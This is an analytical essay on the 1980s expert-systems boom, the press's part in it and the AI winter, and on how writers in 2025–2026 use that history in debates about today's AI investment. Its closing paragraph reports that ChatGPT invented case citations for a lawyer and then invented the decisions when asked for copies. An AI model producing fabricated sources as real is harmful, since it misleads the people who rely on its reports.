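Time estimated that businesses and governments had 1,000 to 3,000 expert systems in daily use, in the same article that printed the $25 million figure for XCON. The article mentions a book from 1986 and quotes an IBM executive who describes events of 1984 as three years old, so it dates from about 1987 or early 1988. The slump was just beginning then, so the estimate does not show how many systems survived it. The article also reported that scarcely a handful of systems had existed eighteen months earlier, but growth of 50 percent a year, the rate it gave, could not have produced a thousand in that time.

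Companies did put some of the systems to use. IBM had 50 running, and the chemical company Du Pont had 200. Many of Du Pont's were presumably small, since its AI director credited their spread to cheap software for personal computers. American Express used a program from Inference to help decide whether to approve unusual purchases. The first version had 520 rules and took six months to build, and Phillips reports an annual return of 45 to 67 percent from productivity savings alone. By the beginning of 1990, Cutter Information Corp. counted several hundred medium-sized and large systems in operation and several thousand smaller ones, for jobs such as running help desks and troubleshooting equipment.

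Over the next decade the technology remained in use, but under other names. Senator notes that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products. Programmers in the 1990s called much the same thing "business logic", as Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* explains, and rules also became central to network security. The team that wrote LMI's industrial control software had left in 1986 to found Gensym, which was bringing in $35 million a year by the late 1990s. People in the business told Phillips that once a program succeeded, nobody called it AI any longer. This makes the winter look somewhat worse than it was, because many of the successes were no longer counted as AI.

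### The press as a cause

Phillips writes that in some respects the press "created and then destroyed the artificial intelligence industry", but the press has a smaller part in the thesis's list of causes. The list includes inexperienced managers from universities, confusion between selling products and selling advice, incompatible software, expensive hardware and a failure to notice the rise of the PC. Only the final cause, a failure to manage the expectations of customers and the press, concerns publicity. Phillips holds the companies partly responsible for that failure. Their executives did nothing to slow the hype because it brought them customers and money.

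The evidence that the press mattered is strongest for the boom. Teknowledge sold shares to the public in March 1986 at 81 times its projected annual earnings, and Phillips thinks excitement rather than revenue made such offerings possible. Publicity also led companies to buy Symbolics machines when they had no idea what to do with them. Symbolics may have believed the publicity too. In an October 1989 headline, Forbes accused it of "Believing Its Own Press Clippings", and the ten-year leases fit that description. This is some evidence against Schank's view that the press was irrelevant.

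But magazines weren't the only source of these expectations. *Time* described young enthusiasts selling flashy systems to equally dazzled people in corporate research departments, who then built prototypes on exotic hardware. By the mid-1980s, some of these corporations had begun to find AI expensive and impractical. More cautious reporting might have kept the boom smaller, with fewer companies to fail, but a Symbolics machine would still have cost twice as much as a Sun. Hendler (2008) argued in *Avoiding Another AI Winter* that the field could prevent a second winter if it took action. His claim is more plausible if the causes were largely managerial and financial, as Gill's findings suggest.

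Press criticism seems to have followed the market's decline. Phillips describes this order for the newsmagazines, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the US government, describes it for AI's booms and busts generally: programs end, investment stops, and then the media go quiet or become critical. Time was still reporting that expert systems had "exploded onto the commercial scene" at about the time LMI went bankrupt or shortly afterward, although the same article warned that truly intelligent machines might be centuries away.

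For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected every New York Times article from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, judged whether it was optimistic or pessimistic about AI, and marked particular hopes and worries. The share of articles discussing AI began to fall around 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. Worry about a lack of progress peaked in 1988, when one article described an industry in "retrenchment" after a "failure to live up to its promises". Over the full thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

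The 1988 peak came after LMI's bankruptcy and DARPA's decision on the land vehicle, which suggests that this coverage followed the market's decline. But the evidence is thin. Yearly totals can't show whether a negative article in 1987 came before or after a canceled order. Worry about progress is measured as a share of a small and shrinking number of AI articles, so a few stories could change it, and only one of three workers had to mark a paragraph for it to count. An article that mentioned only "expert systems" would not have been counted.

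The data also begin in 1986, too late to show whether press enthusiasm came before or after the investment boom, and they cover a general newspaper, not the business press. A similar count for Business Week and Fortune, starting around 1980, would be a much better test of whether the press helped create the market.

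## How the episode is used in arguments about AI today

Writers who cite the 1980s to warn about today's AI boom seldom mention the magazines. They point to the AI winter, the fate of expert systems or a failed forecast, and the best-known examples do not mention Business Week's cover. This matters because a story about credulous headlines supports different conclusions from one about a failed market, and the evidence for the failed market is much better.

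### Who cites it, and for what

Melanie Mitchell returned to the subject in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), 36 years after her complaint about the popular press. The paper opens with promises that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020, then quotes Drew McDermott on the AI winter. From the 1980s she cites only the winter, not the press coverage, and she treats it as one round of a repeating cycle. An apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies fund the work, progress stalls, and funding dries up. She thought the cycle was "likely to continue". During the winter, when she finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

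She shortened McDermott's words, leaving out the phrase "to sketch a worst case scenario" and any sign that he thought the scenario unlikely, which makes him sound more prophetic. Her account of why expert systems failed doesn't depend on the quotation, though. Human experts rely on common sense without noticing it, so it never got into the rules, and the programs broke down in unfamiliar situations. She thought deep learning, which trains brain-inspired networks on large amounts of data, was brittle too, because the networks often learn statistical shortcuts instead of the concepts their makers intend.

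In a newspaper column from around the end of 2020, the science journalist John Horgan used a 1984 forecast and the AI winter that followed to argue that machines will never equal human intelligence, though he called this "my guess and my hope". The forecast appeared in an article he had edited at IEEE Spectrum, a technology magazine. In it, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace doctors, lawyers, financial specialists and other experts. When Horgan tracked him down in about 1998 to ask how the predictions had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed, said, "You've got a mean streak," and conceded that AI had fallen short. Because the forecast was a researcher's own and appeared in a magazine for engineers, it is poor evidence that journalists distort what scientists tell them.

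In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (*Communications of the ACM*, February 2025), the historian Thomas Haigh compared earlier AI with today's. He cited the expert-systems boom but no magazine cover. In both periods, he wrote, people applied the name "AI" to an arbitrary collection of technologies, needed the fastest computers and promoted the results heavily. But earlier AI was mostly academic, funded by government and rarely used outside the laboratory, while today's is commercial, funded by investors and already used across the big technology companies' products. Haigh still called language models "engines of bullshit", and he expected investors to be disappointed even if the technology lived up to the hype.

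In *NLP Meets the World* (2025), Shomir Wilson of Pennsylvania State University draws on the AI winter to advise researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, on talking to reporters. Wilson recommends that they explain what a word like "predict" or "reason" means for a program, use a plainer term if there is one, and describe what a test actually measures. Wilson adds that they can point to older successes, such as spam filters and early search engines, to show that research takes time to mature.

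Wilson's history supports this advice only loosely. Wilson takes it from Hendler, who blamed the 1980s winter on three things: earlier cuts in government funding that took five to ten years to have their full effect, cheap new hardware, and researchers who disowned expert systems after they had succeeded in industry. Disowning a success is a failure of communication, but it is the opposite of over-claiming. Broken promises appear only as part of the case for the funding cuts. Wilson gives the advice a firmer basis by arguing that realism would do researchers little harm compared with a sudden collapse of public interest.

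In *The AI History That Explains Fears of a Bubble* (TIME, December 2025), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson blame a lack of testing and argue that hype sustained the optimism about expert systems. They describe a program that suggested a man's infection might have come from amniocentesis, a procedure for pregnant women, because nobody had written a rule about the patient's sex. After the winter, DARPA tied its grants to scores on standard tests, and methods that learn from data prevailed. Koch and Peterson worry that no such test exists for much of what people now want from AI, such as a good slide presentation. Their history is a little too simple, since the builders of MYCIN and XCON did test their programs. But XCON did far better on its fifty test orders than in its first months of regular use, which supports their main point.

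Senator made the fullest comparison, at the 2026 AAAI conference. By his count, papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from one at the 2022 conference to 264 in 2025. The first conference, in 1980, had eight with "expert" in the title. He writes that the "most obvious lesson" is for researchers to be careful about their claims, but he doesn't predict another winter. In his scheme, a boom can end in disillusionment, as it did for expert systems, or in "realism", when interest subsides gradually to a level the technology can support. It can also end in "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. He hopes for realism and calls explosion "not inconceivable".

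In TechRadar's *The next big lemming-like rush will be to artificial intelligence* (2026), Wayne Williams quotes a February 1985 editorial in InfoWorld, a computer magazine, which defined "AI-hype" as "vacuous programs that promise to make decisions for the user". The editorial was a warning, so it is evidence against the idea that the press accepted the hype uncritically. It also described hypothetical software that could produce a sales report and add a bar chart of the European market on request. Williams points out that this is now routine, so the idea was sound but about forty years early.

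### The argument from precedent

These warnings draw on an argument that few of the writers set out in full:

1. In the mid-1980s the press announced abilities that the products lacked.
2. Disappointment followed, and the money left.
3. Coverage of AI today looks much the same.
4. So the same thing will probably happen again.

The claim about the press fits the slogans but not all the coverage, since Fortune, Compute! and Financial World also printed doubts. Disappointment followed, but the market also had problems that better journalism would not have solved, such as cheap workstations and inexperienced managers. Putting a headline from 1984 beside one from 2026 can illustrate the resemblance to today's coverage, but the resemblance is hard to measure, and the products behind the headlines may have little in common.

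People who cite the episode to argue that "the same thing" is happening today may mean that headlines overstate what AI can do, that investment is outrunning revenue, or that the technology is a dead end. Any of these could be true without the others.

### Headlines and abilities

In August 1984, John McDermott could name only three recent expert systems in operation besides DEC's own. In late 2026, more than a billion people use AI. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture that October, settling a central question about which optimization problems are hard even to approximate. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, while a reader of Business Week in 1984 had no comparable way to check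 whether AI was "here".

Some of the skeptics' evidence has dated quickly. Haigh altered a few words in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with a car behind one of three doors, so that switching doors no longer improved the odds. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six of his versions, and he concluded that it was "just faking it". The mistakes were real, but AI systems have since answered questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, which a system that only repeated familiar puzzles could not do. Mitchell listed "conversational companions" among the technologies that had turned out to be harder than expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year.

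Her broader argument has lasted better. She wrote that solving complex mathematical problems had proved relatively easy for machines, and that people underrate the difficulty of what they do without thinking, such as carrying on a conversation or walking down a crowded sidewalk. Conversation has arguably become easy for machines since then. But a run of great proofs by machines is roughly what we would expect if she is right, and it is little evidence that they can walk down a crowded sidewalk.

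Headlines can still overstate what AI does. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Making slide presentations is open-ended, as is much of what lawyers and managers do. A reporter who treats an AI's proof as evidence that AI can do those jobs is drawing a conclusion the proof doesn't support.

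Predictions with target dates also have a poor record. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, collected 239 public predictions that named a target year. Of the 124 whose outcomes it reports, 13 (about a tenth) came true on time. But Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 concerned self-driving cars, so the result depends heavily on one person and one industry.

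### Investment and revenue

The comparison with the 1980s is more persuasive when it is about money. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and the possibility that politics would slow data center construction. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 46 percent of its market value in seven weeks that fall, by Huxiu's figures. That same fall, though, the AI developer Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

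Falling share prices show that investors are less confident about future profits, not that customers are refusing to pay. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They write that past busts happened when companies built ahead of paying customers, and that AI companies have not done so yet. Symbolics, which had ten-year leases, did build ahead of paying customers.

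The 143 percent covers only the data centers already running. To pay for those that companies have committed to for the next two years, Warren and Gildea calculate, revenue must grow by 64 percent a year. Over two years that means

1.64 × 1.64 ≈ 2.7

times today's revenue. Revenue could double by late 2028, a triumph in most industries, and still fall well short.

Today's equivalent of the artificial market that DARPA created would be AI developers renting computers with investors' money, or suppliers financing their own customers. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) lists "circular demand" among the ways an AI bubble could form. Infrastructure revenue overstates what AI users are willing to pay to the extent that it comes from such arrangements.

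A fall in prices does not have to lead to an AI winter. According to a Huxiu study, private investment in AI has not dropped by more than 22 percent in any year since 2013. When investors tired of one kind of AI, such as computer vision, they moved to another. The study treats the late 1980s as the only time the field lost money and people together, and notes that attendance at the AAAI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024. Today's larger boom could do more damage if it fails, but it also has more kinds of customers and more uses to fall back on.

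*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how innovations spread through networks. Depending on conditions, the model's market either approaches a steady state or swings chaotically between boom and bust. The paper likens today's investment to the speculation in expert systems. The model shows how a cycle could arise, but not that one is under way. The paper acknowledges that economic dynamics alone did not cause the earlier winters.

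### Whether the technology is a dead end

Expert systems are a weak precedent for the claim that today's AI is a dead end, because the two technologies acquire knowledge so differently. People had to extract each of XCON's rules from a specialist and keep it up to date, whereas a large language model learns from enormous quantities of text.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses the 1980s to argue for optimism. It starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we know more than we can tell". If so, rules could capture only the most regular part of what an expert knows. Language models avoid this limit because nobody has to put the knowledge into words first. The argument explains why this obstacle is gone, but language models could have others.

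The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a more careful case for limits. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, Brooks (2026) grants that current machine learning has had "tremendous success after success". He compares it to steam power, which repeatedly transformed the world over about two hundred years but was no use for airplanes or rockets. He writes that current methods may also reach their limits, and that since nobody knows when, researchers should already be working on successors. The comparison does not imply that current methods are a dead end, since steam turbines still generate electricity. In another post, Brooks places generative AI and humanoid robots in the cycle of hype he described at thirty-three, but adds that his optimism about AI at that age proved well founded.

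The livelier disagreement in late 2026 is about pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organizational change will determine how fast it affects the world. The history of expert systems gives their argument some support, since Gill traced the short lives of many early systems mainly to management rather than technical failure.

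The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved in the other direction that same month. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics. This forecast is close to what Hayes-Roth predicted in 1984, but Patel is starting from far stronger results. It still assumes that progress in mathematics is a good guide to progress in work that is harder to check, and the chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that.

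### How much one episode can support

Writers disagree about how many AI winters there have been, which matters because a single precedent would be weak evidence for a prediction, even if it closely resembled the present. Mitchell counts an earlier winter in the 1970s, as does Garvey (2018) in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*. Haigh, in an earlier column for Communications of the ACM, argues that the 1970s winter "never happened" and that AI research grew steadily through the decade, which would leave only one winter rather than a cycle.

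Warren and Gildea use a larger sample from other industries, taken from Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. The study found some 200 booms that needed a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. This is a better guide to AI shares than the fate of Symbolics, but the figures depend on which events count as booms, and the ones that ended badly are easier to find.

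Memory also distorts the record of predictions. People repeat the headline "Artificial Intelligence: It's Here" because an AI winter followed, and they tend to forget enthusiastic headlines that turned out to be right. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a 2016 review by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, found that the best-known predictions from 1956 to 1973 make that period seem more hyped than it was. It also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow commercial programs, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The failure of expert systems is therefore weak evidence against forecasts of human-level AI, because most experts in the 1980s weren't making such forecasts.

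A technology can also succeed after its market crashes. Haigh's own examples show this. European investors paid for far too many American railroads in the nineteenth century, and the railroads transformed the country anyway. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 it was no longer among the top fifty, although its sales and profits had grown. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, which calls the analogy with earlier booms "useful but dangerous", separates whether a technology survives from whether future earnings justify the price investors pay. The New Yorker's *Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?* (2025) goes further and calls the story of boom and bust "out of step with the possibilities of a new technology".

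Over-claiming can do harm even when the technology works. In 1985 Mitchell feared that triumphant announcements would make real progress look insignificant. Exaggeration also tends to grow. Garvey quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec on researchers who had promised DARPA too much around 1970 and felt they couldn't promise less in their next proposal, "so they promised more". Senator worries that competing companies will deploy AI without understanding its risks, and that a resulting disaster would bring overly broad regulation and dry up research funding.

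More capable systems can make this danger worse, because people have better reason to rely on them. Haigh argues that the name "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities that a program lacks. He gives the example of Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief full of well-formatted references to cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the opposing lawyers challenged the brief, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too.
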